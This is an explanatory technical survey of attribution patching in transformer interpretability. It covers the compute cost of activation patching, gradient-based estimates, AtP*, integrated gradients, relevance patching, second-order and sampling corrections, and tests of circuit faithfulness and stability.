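4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other component.

Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so components that process only the language or the type of question have similar activations on both, and patching them changes little. A large effect suggests that a component processes the landmark's identity.

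A researcher can also patch in the other direction, copying activations from the clean run into the contrasting one. This shows which components are enough to restore the model's answer, while copying contrasting activations into the clean run shows which components are necessary for it. When the answer depends on two components working together, only patching into the clean run finds both, whereas finding both requires patching into the contrasting run when either is enough by itself. The rest of this section uses patching into the clean run.

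Let a be a component's activation on the clean prompt and a′ its activation on the contrasting prompt. Let F be the chosen output as a function of that activation, with the clean prompt and the model's weights fixed. The effect of patching the component is

F(a′) − F(a).

One run on the clean prompt gives F(a) for all components, but computing F(a′) takes a separate forward pass for each component. The compute required therefore grows in proportion to the number of components.

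### The count for a 70-billion-parameter model

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, illustrate the problem with Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind with 70 billion parameters. According to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the model, it has 80 layers and a residual stream 8,192 numbers wide. The hidden vector in each MLP block is four times as wide, with 32,768 entries, and each entry is a neuron. A neuron has a separate activation at every token, so a prompt of 1,024 tokens has

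80 × 32,768 × 1,024 ≈ 2.7 billion

neuron positions to patch. At 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per forward pass, patching them all takes about 3.8 × 10²³ FLOPs. Google DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs at 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. Measuring every neuron's effect on a single pair of prompts would therefore use about two thirds as much compute as training the model.

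The cost is much lower for larger components:

| What the researcher patches | Forward passes | FLOPs | Time on one A100 at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each MLP block, at all tokens together | 80 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 37 seconds |
| Each attention head, at all tokens together | 5,120 | 7.3 × 10¹⁷ | 39 minutes |
| Each attention head at each token | 5.2 million | 7.5 × 10²⁰ | 28 days |
| Each neuron at each token | 2.7 billion | 3.8 × 10²³ | 39 years |

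Caching would reduce this computation. Patching a neuron changes nothing in earlier layers or at earlier tokens, so a program could store the results of the clean run and recompute only what comes later. On average, that is about half the layers and half the tokens, which cuts the work to about a quarter, or 10²³ FLOPs. The cache would hold each layer's input and its attention keys and values, about 4 GB, so memory would not be a constraint. But the search would still take one A100 about ten years for a single prompt pair, and researchers usually want an average over many.

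A researcher could also patch whole layers first and then split only those with large effects into heads or neurons. This takes much less compute, but it can miss a layer in which two important neurons have opposite effects.

### Estimating all the effects at once

Neel Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating the effects from a gradient. He began the project at Anthropic, and he credits much of it to the interpretability team there. The method replaces F with its first-order Taylor expansion, which is the straight line that touches F at the clean activation:

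F(a′) ≈ F(a) + (a′ − a) · ∂F/∂a.

Subtracting F(a) from both sides gives the estimated effect of patching:

F(a′) − F(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂F/∂a.

The estimate is the change in the activation multiplied by the slope of the output at the starting point. For a component with many entries, such as the output of an attention head, the dot product multiplies entry by entry and adds the results.

This formula needs three quantities for each component, and two forward passes and one backward pass supply them for all components. A forward pass on the clean prompt gives every a, and a forward pass on the contrasting prompt gives every a′. A backward pass from the clean output gives every ∂F/∂a, because backpropagation computes the derivative with respect to each activation. Like patching, each derivative accounts for all later computation that depends on the component. The only remaining work is one subtraction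 and one multiplication for each activation.

With frozen weights, the three runs take about 4.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs for Chinchilla and a 1,024-token prompt. That is about 900 million times less compute than patching each neuron, and would take an A100 less than 1.5 seconds at peak speed. For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimated that attribution patching would need about 30,000 times less compute than activation patching to score every attention head at every token of a 100-token prompt.

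The method does not save memory, because the backward pass needs stored activations. The formula's inputs also take up memory. For Chinchilla's neurons, the clean activations, the contrasting activations and the gradients each take up 5.4 GB at 16 bits, although a program can process them one layer at a time. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports a similar result for a related technique that replaces weights instead of activations. A gradient approximation cut the time needed to screen attention heads from hundreds or thousands of seconds to a few seconds, but peak memory stayed about the same and sometimes rose slightly.

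### An example with one neuron

Suppose a neuron affects how a later attention head splits its attention between two names, "Mary" and "John". When the neuron's activation is a, the head gives "Mary" the weight σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) and "John" the rest. The output F(a) is the model's preference for "Mary" as the next word, and it equals 4σ(a).

Let the neuron's activation be 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrasting prompt. Activation patching measures

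F(0) − F(1) = 2.00 − 2.92 = −0.92.

The slope of F at a = 1 is 4σ(1)(1 − σ(1)) = 0.79, so attribution patching estimates

(0 − 1) × 0.79 = −0.79.

The estimate has the right sign but is about 15 per cent too small, because the curve gets steeper between 1 and 0. An error of this size would rarely matter to someone looking for the most important neurons among millions.

### Where a straight line is good enough

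Nanda compared estimated and exact effects in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John that Kevin Wang and colleagues studied. The two agreed well for the outputs of attention heads and for their queries, keys and values, but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP block.

Attribution patching relies on a linear approximation, which is less accurate for large changes such as replacing the whole residual stream. Normalization makes this worse because it rescales the residual stream to a standard length, so its derivative is zero along the vector's current direction. This matters little when one head's output changes slightly, but it can badly distort the estimate when a very different vector of similar length replaces the original. Nanda suggested treating the scaling factor as a constant during the backward pass. In a simplified geometric analysis, Kramár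 and colleagues found that this generally reduces the error if the two vectors are more than 60 degrees apart, but often increases it if they are closer.

Exact patching takes little compute for these large components because there are so few of them. Neurons and heads are too numerous to patch one by one, but patching each one makes a smaller change, so the gradient tends to be more accurate for them.

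Accuracy also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods in models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, the estimated and exact effects correlated at 0.946. In a second model, π0.5, attribution patching predicted a large positive effect for one type of change to the prompt, while activation patching measured a negative one.

### Scoring the connections between components

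Researchers often want to know how components work together as well as which ones matter. They treat the model as a graph, with an edge from each component to every later one that uses its output. A circuit is a set of components and edges that performs a particular task. To measure an edge exactly, researchers change what one component contributes to another's input while keeping its contributions to all other components the same. The number of edges grows with the square of the number of components, so the compute needed to measure every edge exactly grows faster than the compute needed to measure every component.

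Nanda extended attribution patching to edges, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned the extension into a method for finding circuits, called edge attribution patching. It depends on the structure of the residual stream. The input to a later component is the sum of the outputs of all earlier ones, so the derivative with respect to any one term of the sum equals the derivative with respect to the whole sum. The estimated effect of an edge from component A to component B is therefore

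(change in A's output) · (derivative of F with respect to B's input).

One backward pass gives the second factor for every B, so two forward passes and one backward pass are again enough. The method then ranks the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps those with the largest.

Syed and colleagues compared edge attribution patching with ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), an earlier method that goes through the graph, testing edges by activation patching and removing those with little effect. They measured how well each method recovered the edges of circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand for three tasks. Edge attribution patching did best on two tasks, and ACDC did best on the third. They tried plain activation patching of every edge on only one task, which uses a very small model, because it required too much compute even on GPT-2 small.

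The individual estimates were much less accurate than this success suggests. On the task of completing the documentation of Python functions, which used a very small model, the estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the exact effects and were typically about twice as large. A method can still recover a circuit from such scores if the important edges rank near the top. The hand-made circuits are also an imperfect standard, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge, so agreement with them does not prove that a method has found the most important edges. Running ACDC only on the edges that attribution patching kept gave better results than attribution patching alone.

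Using gradients also restricts the choice of output. ACDC's developers recommended KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions have moved from the original ones. It is zero when nothing has changed and never negative, so the unpatched clean run is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero, and every attribution score would be zero too. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using outputs such as the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers.

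For edges between individual neurons, storage becomes the limit. Kramár and colleagues calculated that the scores can take up many times more space than the MLP weights. A model with Chinchilla's dimensions has about 3.4 trillion neuron-to-neuron edges at each token, and their scores would fill 6.8 TB at 16 bits. Kramár and colleagues suggest looking for ways to compute only the largest scores.

### Why attribution patching misses some components

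A researcher can easily correct an overestimate by patching the highest-scoring components exactly and discarding those that don't matter. An underestimate is more serious because an important component may rank too low for anyone to check. Kramár and colleagues therefore focused on underestimates. They found two common causes, developed a fix for each, and called the improved method AtP\*.

**Saturated attention.** An attention head uses the softmax function to turn its scores for earlier tokens into weights that add up to one. When one token already has nearly all the weight, a small change in the scores barely changes the weights, so the gradient is close to zero. A large change can still move the attention elsewhere. In the example of the two names, if the clean activation is 6 instead of 1, the head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.9975 and the slope of F is only 0.0099. Attribution patching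 estimates that patching the activation to 0 changes the output by −0.06, but the true change is −1.99, more than thirty times as large. If the clean activation is 0 and the contrasting one is 6, attribution patching overestimates the effect, giving 6 when the true value is 1.99.

AtP\* fixes this for queries and keys, the vectors that determine the attention scores. It recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after it. To estimate a query's effect, it computes new attention weights from the contrasting run's query and the clean run's keys, then multiplies the change in the weights by the derivative of the output with respect to them. If a in the example is the attention score that a query produces, the weight on "Mary" changes by 0.5 − 0.9975 = −0.4975. The derivative of F with respect to the weight is 4, so the estimate is −1.99, which is exact because the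 rest of the example is linear.

Keys are harder to handle, because changing one key can alter the attention of every later token. In a simple program, the number of operations would grow with the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues reduced this to the square by using the fact that changing one key rescales the weights on all the other tokens by the same factor. For all queries and keys together, the repair takes less compute than two forward passes. It requires the attention weights and their derivatives, which fused attention kernels normally don't store.

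The repair doesn't improve the estimates for components earlier in the network. If a neuron affects the output via a query in a saturated head, as in the example, its estimate still depends on the gradient through the softmax.

Attribution patching's linear approximation can have a large relative error when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. The direct effect reaches the output through the residual stream, and the indirect effect comes from changing what later layers do. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of +0.10. If the approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, it gives −0.99, and the estimated total falls to +0.01, a tenth of the true value.

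The repair, called GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer. Each time, it blocks the gradient that would flow through that layer's blocks and leaves the residual stream open. If the blocked layer carried one of the cancelling effects, the other effect shows up in the estimate. For a model with L layers, the final score is

(|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |e_L|) / (L − 1),

where e₁ is the estimate with layer 1 blocked, and so on. The divisor is L − 1 because blocking the component's own layer removes its effect entirely.

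Suppose the model in the example has ten layers and the indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight gives 0.01. The score is 1.08/9 = 0.12, close to the true effect of 0.10. In an 80-layer model, the one large estimate would have less weight in the average, and the score would be about 0.02.

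GradDrop adds L backward passes, all starting from the same clean forward pass, although reusing intermediate results reduces the compute to the equivalent of (L + 1)/2 passes. For Chinchilla, 80 extra backward passes with frozen weights would take about 37 seconds on an A100 at peak speed, which is far longer than the original estimate takes but negligible compared with 39 years.

Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation explained why the neurons that GradDrop rescued had been missed. For the three most serious misses in the largest model they tested, they divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. For two of the neurons, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total, so indirect effects must have cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect routes.

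These repairs deal with two specific problems. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of attribution patching's error to how the network after the patched component responds. Later methods try to correct this error.

### Tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran separate experiments on neurons and on the parts of attention heads (queries, keys, values and outputs), and counted each neuron or head part at each token as a separate component. They used the log probability the model gave to the correct next word as the output.

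Some experiments used a single pair of prompts. In one pair, the model had to name the country Barcelona is in, and the contrasting prompt was about Beijing. In another, it had to work out who received a drink. The third pair consisted of unrelated passages from a collection of training text, which tested whether the methods needed carefully matched prompts. Other experiments averaged effects over 120 prompt pairs about people and objects, or over 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an".

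They checked the estimates against the true effects, which they measured by activation patching. This was feasible because the prompts were short; the Barcelona prompt has only seven tokens.

They then asked how many forward passes a researcher would need to find the K components with the largest true effects. The researcher first computes the estimates, then patches components one by one, from the highest estimate down, until all of the top K have been found. With a perfect ranking, the patching would take exactly K forward passes. Badly underestimating even one of the top K can greatly increase the number of passes, because the researcher has to patch everything ranked above it first.

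They compared attribution patching with four methods that use only forward passes:

- **Iterative search** patches components individually in random order.
- **Subsampling** patches random sets of components together. It scores each component by comparing the average effect of the sets that include it with the average effect of those that don't.
- **Blocks** divides the components into fixed groups and patches each group as a whole. It then searches the groups with the largest effects.
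- **Hierarchical search** places small groups inside larger ones and narrows the search level by level.

The last three methods assume that the effect of patching several components together is roughly the sum of their separate effects.

Attribution patching found the important components with less compute than any of these methods, and AtP\* improved on it. Both were only somewhat less effective on the unrelated passages. Relaxing the target from finding all of the top components to finding 90 per cent of them showed that AtP\* had seriously underestimated the importance of only a small minority.

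GradDrop runs extra backward passes whether or not there are hidden components to find, so it can slow the search when there are none. Cancellation also tends to depend on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts removes much of the problem without GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. For averages over many pairs, they recommend only the softmax repair for attention components and the unmodified method for neurons.

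AtP\* ranked the components noticeably worse on the 120 pairs about people and objects when clean activations were patched into the contrasting run, and this result remains unexplained. Researchers therefore have less reason to trust its estimates of which components are enough to restore an answer.

The experiments measured how well each method ranked the components, so they give no direct evidence on whether the estimated effect sizes were accurate. They also covered only one model family, whose largest model is about a sixth the size of Chinchilla. A full test on a much larger model with long prompts would require the measurements that attribution patching is meant to avoid.

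### Checking for missed components

Kramár and colleagues offer a statistical test that bounds the size of any missed effect without patching every component. The researcher first sets aside the components with the highest estimates (1,024 in the published examples). The program then repeatedly picks a random set from the rest, patches it all at once and records the effect.

The program estimates each remaining component's effect as the difference between the average effect of the sets that contain it and the average effect of those that don't. The researcher then uses Welch's t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages, to test the hypothesis that the component's true effect is at least some threshold θ. If this hypothesis can be rejected for every remaining component, the researcher can conclude, at a chosen confidence level such as 99 per cent, that none has an effect as large as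 θ. Repeating the test with different thresholds gives the lowest θ for which this conclusion holds.

Every forward pass gives information about all the remaining components, so the test can take much less compute than patching them individually. It works especially well for averages over many prompts, because each random set can use a different prompt pair. In the example with many prompts, the test took much less compute than patching the top 1,024 components on every pair. In an example with a single pair, where AtP\* had missed a large effect, the upper limit settled near that effect's true size fairly early.

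The test assumes that the measured effects are roughly normally distributed and approximately additive. If components interact, the estimate for each one is off by its total interaction with the others times the probability of including a component in a set. Kramár and colleagues used probabilities of 1 and 3 per cent in their subsampling experiments, which keeps this error small unless the interactions are strong.

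## Correcting the errors of attribution patching at limited cost

Attribution patching's linear estimates are wrong whenever the output changes nonlinearly. A researcher who can run a few hundred extra passes, but not billions, can reduce the error by using them to compute more gradients or second derivatives, or to measure selected components exactly. Two other methods need no extra passes because they change how the backward pass computes derivatives.

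### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the slope at the clean activation with the average slope along the straight line from a to a′:

F(a′) − F(a) = (a′ − a) · (average of ∂F/∂a between a and a′).

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this equation is exact if only one component changes. A program approximates the average by computing the gradient at several points on the line. In the earlier example of a saturated attention head, the output was 4σ(a) and the activation a fell from 6 to 0. Attribution patching estimated the effect as −0.06, but the true effect was −1.99. The slopes at a = 5.25, 3.75, 2.25 and 0.75 are 0.02, 0.09, 0.35 and 0.87, which average 0.33. Multiplying this average by the change of −6 gives −1.99.

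*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports a similar improvement in Pythia-70m, a six-layer model. McCann replaced each layer's output with its average value and measured the change in the model's loss. The correlation with the measured effects was 0.05 for attribution patching and 0.98 for integrated gradients with 32 points. The comparison covers only six components, all of them large, and a straight line is a poor approximation for large components.

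This version takes more compute than exact patching. Each component needs its own path, so a path with ten points takes ten forward and ten backward passes per component, whereas exact patching takes one forward pass. Zhang and Wang estimated that this version would need about 25 GPU-days per task for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B, with 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Patching the same heads exactly would take 1,024 forward passes per prompt.

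Researchers who look for circuits therefore use a version that needs less compute, called EAP-IG, which Michael Hanna and colleagues proposed in 2024. It moves the whole input from the contrasting prompt to the clean one in a few steps, and each step's backward pass gives gradients for every edge in the model. With five steps, the 70-billion-parameter example would take about five seconds on an A100 at peak speed. But because all the activations change together, an edge's score also depends on how the other edges are changing, and the equation above no longer guarantees that the score equals the exact effect of patching that edge alone.

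Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, identified another weakness. EAP-IG gives the gradients from all K steps equal weight:

score = (a_K − a₀) · (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{K−1}) / K,

where a_k is the activation after k steps and g_k is the gradient there. An activation may stay still for nine steps and make its whole move in the tenth, in which case only the last gradient is relevant. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the distance the activation moves in that step:

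score = g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1}).

This takes the same number of passes. Wu and colleagues proved that when the output is the sum of several branches, the exact (continuous) form of this score ranks the branches by their true patching effects, and that integrated gradients can rank them incorrectly.

### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the derivative with a propagation coefficient. The coefficients come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026), one of several later papers to use the technique, describes it as a replacement model with the same forward pass and a different backward pass.

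*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) treats several quantities as constants during the backward pass, including the scaling factor in each normalization step and the attention weights. It handles nonlinear functions similarly, such as GELU, which computes x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is between 0 and 1. Holding Φ(x) constant makes the coefficient equal to Φ(x), which is the slope of the line from the origin to the current point. This line approximates the effect of a large change in x better than the tangent at the current point does. In gated MLP blocks, which multiply two signals that depend on the same input, *RelP* halves the gradient to avoid counting the input twice.

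The method still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Jafari and colleagues compared it with exact patching on 100 pairs of sentences like the one about Mary and John, in eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. The gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects rose from 0.006 to 0.956.

However, holding the attention weights constant discards some information. The neuron in the saturated example affects the output only by changing an attention weight, so relevance patching would give it a score of zero.

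In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) kept the gradient through the attention weights but changed how the backward pass computes it, to address what they call attention self-repair. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens with value 1 and ignores a third with value 0. Lowering the attention score of either of the first two shifts weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. The gradient for each score is therefore close to zero, even though lowering both scores would change the output.

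Their method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the attention weights more evenly. Tokens with different content then have enough weight to affect the gradient.
- It treats the scaling factor in normalization as a constant, as relevance patching does.
- It halves the gradient where two quantities with a common input multiply each other. If an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180. The ordinary gradient predicts that setting the input to zero would lower the product by 360, and halving it gives the correct 180.

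GIM estimates the effect of changing several components together. Patching one component at a time measures each component's individual effect, so the two methods can disagree even when both are accurate. Zhang and Wang compared GIM's scores with exact patching of single heads in 13 combinations of model and task, and found GIM significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching in 12 of them. This is evidence against using GIM to estimate individual effects, but it is little evidence of how well GIM estimates the joint effects it was designed for.

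### Adding the curvature

Attribution patching's linear approximation ignores curvature, so another remedy is to measure the curvature and add a correction for it. Most of the curvature comes from later layers, so the second derivative of an MLP neuron's own nonlinear function, which takes almost no computation, is not an adequate correction. Zhang and Wang found that, across three model families, the curvature of the final output with respect to a neuron was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Corrections that used only the local curvature had errors above 750 per cent.

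They therefore use the second-order Taylor expansion of the whole network. With δ = a′ − a and g the gradient at a, the estimate is

F(a′) − F(a) ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the component's activation. The program computes the product Hδ without building H. It computes the gradient g in one backward pass, then differentiates g · δ by running a second backward pass through the first. On Pythia-410M, this increased the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

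In the two-name example, when the activation changes from 1 to 0, the extra term moves the estimate from −0.79 to −0.97, closer to the true −0.92. The term helps much less when the activation changes from 6 to 0, because the curve is nearly flat at 6 and its second derivative is small too. The corrected estimate is −0.24, still far from the true −1.99.

For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the path into K equal steps and apply the formula at the start of each. If the function is smooth enough, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K². In the example, five steps give −1.95.

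The table shows some of their results for attention heads. The error is averaged over the five heads with the largest true effects and given as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" means sentences like the one about Mary and John, and "facts" means completing factual statements.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
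|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

A single step made the estimates for Pythia-410M much worse, because the changes in activation were too large for the expansion, so the correction overshot. On factual statements, even five steps left most of the error. The remaining error is puzzling, because integrated gradients on a single component's path should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. On Pythia-410M, raising the number from 10 to 35 didn't reduce the error, which was 18.5 per cent. Something other than curvature must account for part of the measured error, but the experiments don't show what.

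The one-step correction can still recover a component that attribution patching misses. One head in layer 4 of GPT-2, which detects repeated names, has the seventh-largest true effect on the names task, at 0.77. Attribution patching estimated this effect at 0.17 and ranked the head 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, which divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged components had errors that large. Computing the score takes the same Hessian-vector product as the one-step correction, so using it to decide where to apply that correction saves no compute. It is more useful for choosing which components to correct in several steps or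 patch exactly.

The number of passes depends on how many components the researcher wants to correct. Zhang and Wang describe computing one product for all components at once, which keeps the total at two backward passes. For component i, however, that product gives

δᵢHᵢ₁δ₁ + δᵢHᵢ₂δ₂ + …,

which includes its interactions with every other component. Patching component i alone involves only δᵢHᵢᵢδᵢ, and isolating this term exactly takes a separate product for each component. Each product then has to compete with an exact measurement, which needs only a forward pass.

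### Measuring a few components exactly

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, spend the extra passes on activation patching. An exact measurement gives the true effect of one component and also reveals the error in its estimate. If other components have similar errors, the program can correct them without measuring them. The main version of the method, GUIDED-AP, uses 256 measurements per layer on a single prompt:

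1. Attribution patching estimates the effect of every neuron in the layer.
2. The program sorts the neurons by the size of their estimates and divides them into eight equal groups. It picks eight neurons at random from each group and patches these 64 exactly.
3. It subtracts each estimate from the true effect and takes the median of the 64 differences.
4. It patches the 192 other neurons with the largest estimates.
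5. It adds the median difference to the estimate of every neuron it hasn't measured.

The shift helps because the errors on a prompt often have the same sign. In roughly half of the cases on Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of a layer's errors did. The median works better than the mean because a few very large errors don't affect it. The sample also has to represent ordinary neurons. When Zhang and colleagues took the median from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the error rose in eight of nine settings.

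GUIDED-AP was compared with the obvious alternative, which uses the same running time to patch the components with the largest estimates and leaves the rest uncorrected. The comparison covered three layers of each model on names, facts and subject–verb agreement (choosing between a singular and a plural verb). The remaining error in the table is the sum of all absolute errors divided by the sum of all absolute effects.

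| Model and task | Error reduction at equal running time | Remaining error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, names | 17% | 0.94% | 2.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 26% | 1.20% | 1.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B, verbs | 20% | 0.71% | 1.25 |
| Qwen3-32B, names | 17% | 1.09% | 6.52 |
| Qwen3-32B, facts | 18% | 1.09% | 3.54 |
| Qwen3-32B, verbs | 14% | 0.66% | 3.55 |

Gemma ran on one NVIDIA L40S GPU and Qwen3-32B on four. A layer of Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons, so 256 measurements cover 1 per cent of them. At the speed measured on the names task, covering all 42 layers of Gemma would take about a minute and a half per prompt.

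Some of the apparent gain on Qwen3-32B, the larger model, may come from rounding. When the researchers computed the final step of the effects at higher precision and compared the same estimates with them, the reductions fell to between 8 and 14 per cent. The result for names on this model also comes from only ten groups of prompts.

The team also timed derivative-based methods on Gemma-2-9B. These methods corrected only the 256 largest neuron estimates.

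| Method | Error, names | Seconds per layer | Error, facts | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.47% | 0.29 | 1.83% | 0.28 |
| Patching the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.61 | 1.73% | 1.29 |
| Second-order, one step | 1.32% | 18.69 | 1.76% | 18.70 |
| Second-order, five steps | 1.31% | 169.23 | 1.76% | 169.15 |
| Integrated gradients, eight points | 1.31% | 147.10 | 1.76% | 146.56 |
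| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% | 2.69 | 1.23% | 1.30 |
| Patching every neuron | 0 | 125.24 | 0 | 53.43 |

The five-step correction and eight-point integrated gradients took longer on 256 neurons than exact patching took on all 14,336. Exact patching can process many neurons in one batch of forward passes, whereas the other two methods need repeated backward passes for each neuron. In a separate test on attention heads in Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact measurements.

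Plain attribution patching was already within 2 per cent by this measure. Many researchers looking for important neurons won't need to correct such a small error, and the top ten neurons were nearly always right with or without the shift. GUIDED-AP is more useful when the sizes of many small effects matter.

GUIDED-AP's advantage also depends on the accuracy required. To reach 1 per cent error on Gemma's names task, patching the largest estimates took 2,416 measurements and 16.4 seconds per layer, nearly eight times as long as GUIDED-AP. On verbs, it took only 32 measurements and 0.43 seconds, which was faster than GUIDED-AP. On facts, it reached the target with 5,664 measurements in 21.8 seconds, while GUIDED-AP missed it with an error of 1.20 per cent.

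### Reusing errors from earlier prompts

A second version of GUIDED-AP learns from earlier prompts of the same task. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 1,600 exact measurements across 50 groups of calibration prompts.

One correction added each head's average error on the calibration prompts to its estimated average effect over many new prompts. This reduced the error by 75 to 79 per cent on the facts task, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. On the names task in Qwen2.5, however, it raised the error by 52 per cent. This was probably because the program had measured heads mainly on prompts where their estimates were large, and the errors there weren't typical of other prompts.

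The other approach was to predict which heads would have the largest errors on a new prompt, then patch those. The calibration takes time, so this is worthwhile only in a long analysis. With 16 measurements per prompt, the projected break-even point ranged from 1,900 to 24,000 prompts in the settings where learning helped at all. These figures also cover a variant that learns from second derivatives. For an analysis of 1,000 prompts, patching the heads with the largest estimates was significantly better in 108 of 120 comparisons, and learning was significantly better in none.

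### Accurate scores and faithful circuits

After using these scores to choose a circuit, researchers test whether it is faithful, meaning that it behaves like the full model. In the usual test, they hold every edge outside the circuit at its value on the contrasting prompt and change the input from the contrasting prompt to the clean one. Faithfulness is

(change in the circuit's output) / (change in the full model's output),

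and a value of 1 is ideal.

Even perfectly accurate scores for single components can produce an unfaithful circuit, because the faithfulness test changes thousands of components at once. If either of two heads can supply the name "Mary" on its own, patching one leaves the answer unchanged, so both have a true effect of zero. A method that ranks components by these effects will discard both heads, and the resulting circuit will not produce the answer.

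The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, tests circuits of different sizes and combines the results into two scores. CPR measures how well the circuits recover the model's behaviour, and higher is better. CMD measures how far their faithfulness is from 1 in either direction, and lower is better. Circuits that exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer can therefore do well on CPR and badly on CMD.

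Zhang and Wang tested six combinations of model and task from MIB. In five, their five-step correction beat plain attribution patching and EAP-IG on both CPR and CMD, so more accurate estimates usually helped. The exception was the names task in Gemma-2-2B. In a separate test of single heads on that model and task, the error fell from 16.5 per cent with attribution patching to 9.1 per cent with one correction step and 6.6 per cent with five. Over the same sequence, CMD worsened from 0.045 to 0.051 and then 0.054, while CPR improved from 1.28 to 1.35 and then 2.15. EAP-IG had the highest CPR, 3.29, and almost the same CMD as the five-step correction.

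GIM's ranking also depends on the test. Edin and colleagues report that it gets the best results on MIB's circuit task, but Zhang and Wang found it less accurate than plain attribution patching on single heads. An estimate of joint effects may suit the circuit task better because that task changes many components together.

Testing a circuit can take much longer than finding it. On an L40S GPU, Zhang and Wang scored all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds with attribution patching and 4.5 seconds with the five-step correction. MIB's evaluation then took 12 to 24 minutes for either method.

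### How much circuits vary

A circuit also depends on which prompts the researcher used. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small varied from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean when they patched every edge exactly, and often exceeded the mean when they used attribution patching. Better estimates can remove only the variation that attribution patching adds, because the rest comes from the model.

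They then drew 100 random resamples of each dataset and used each resample to search for a circuit, working with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either, averaged 0.56. Changing the search settings could have a larger effect. In one Llama model, a different way of combining scores across prompts produced a circuit whose overlap with a typical one was only 0.09.

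These circuits were often very small. In the comparison of settings, those for the names task had between 3 and 12 edges, and their predictions differed from the full model's on about 70 per cent of prompts or more. Adding or removing a few borderline edges can greatly change the overlap between circuits of this size, so larger and more faithful circuits might be more stable. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. This check need not take much compute, because a researcher can save each prompt's scores and recombine them without running the model again.

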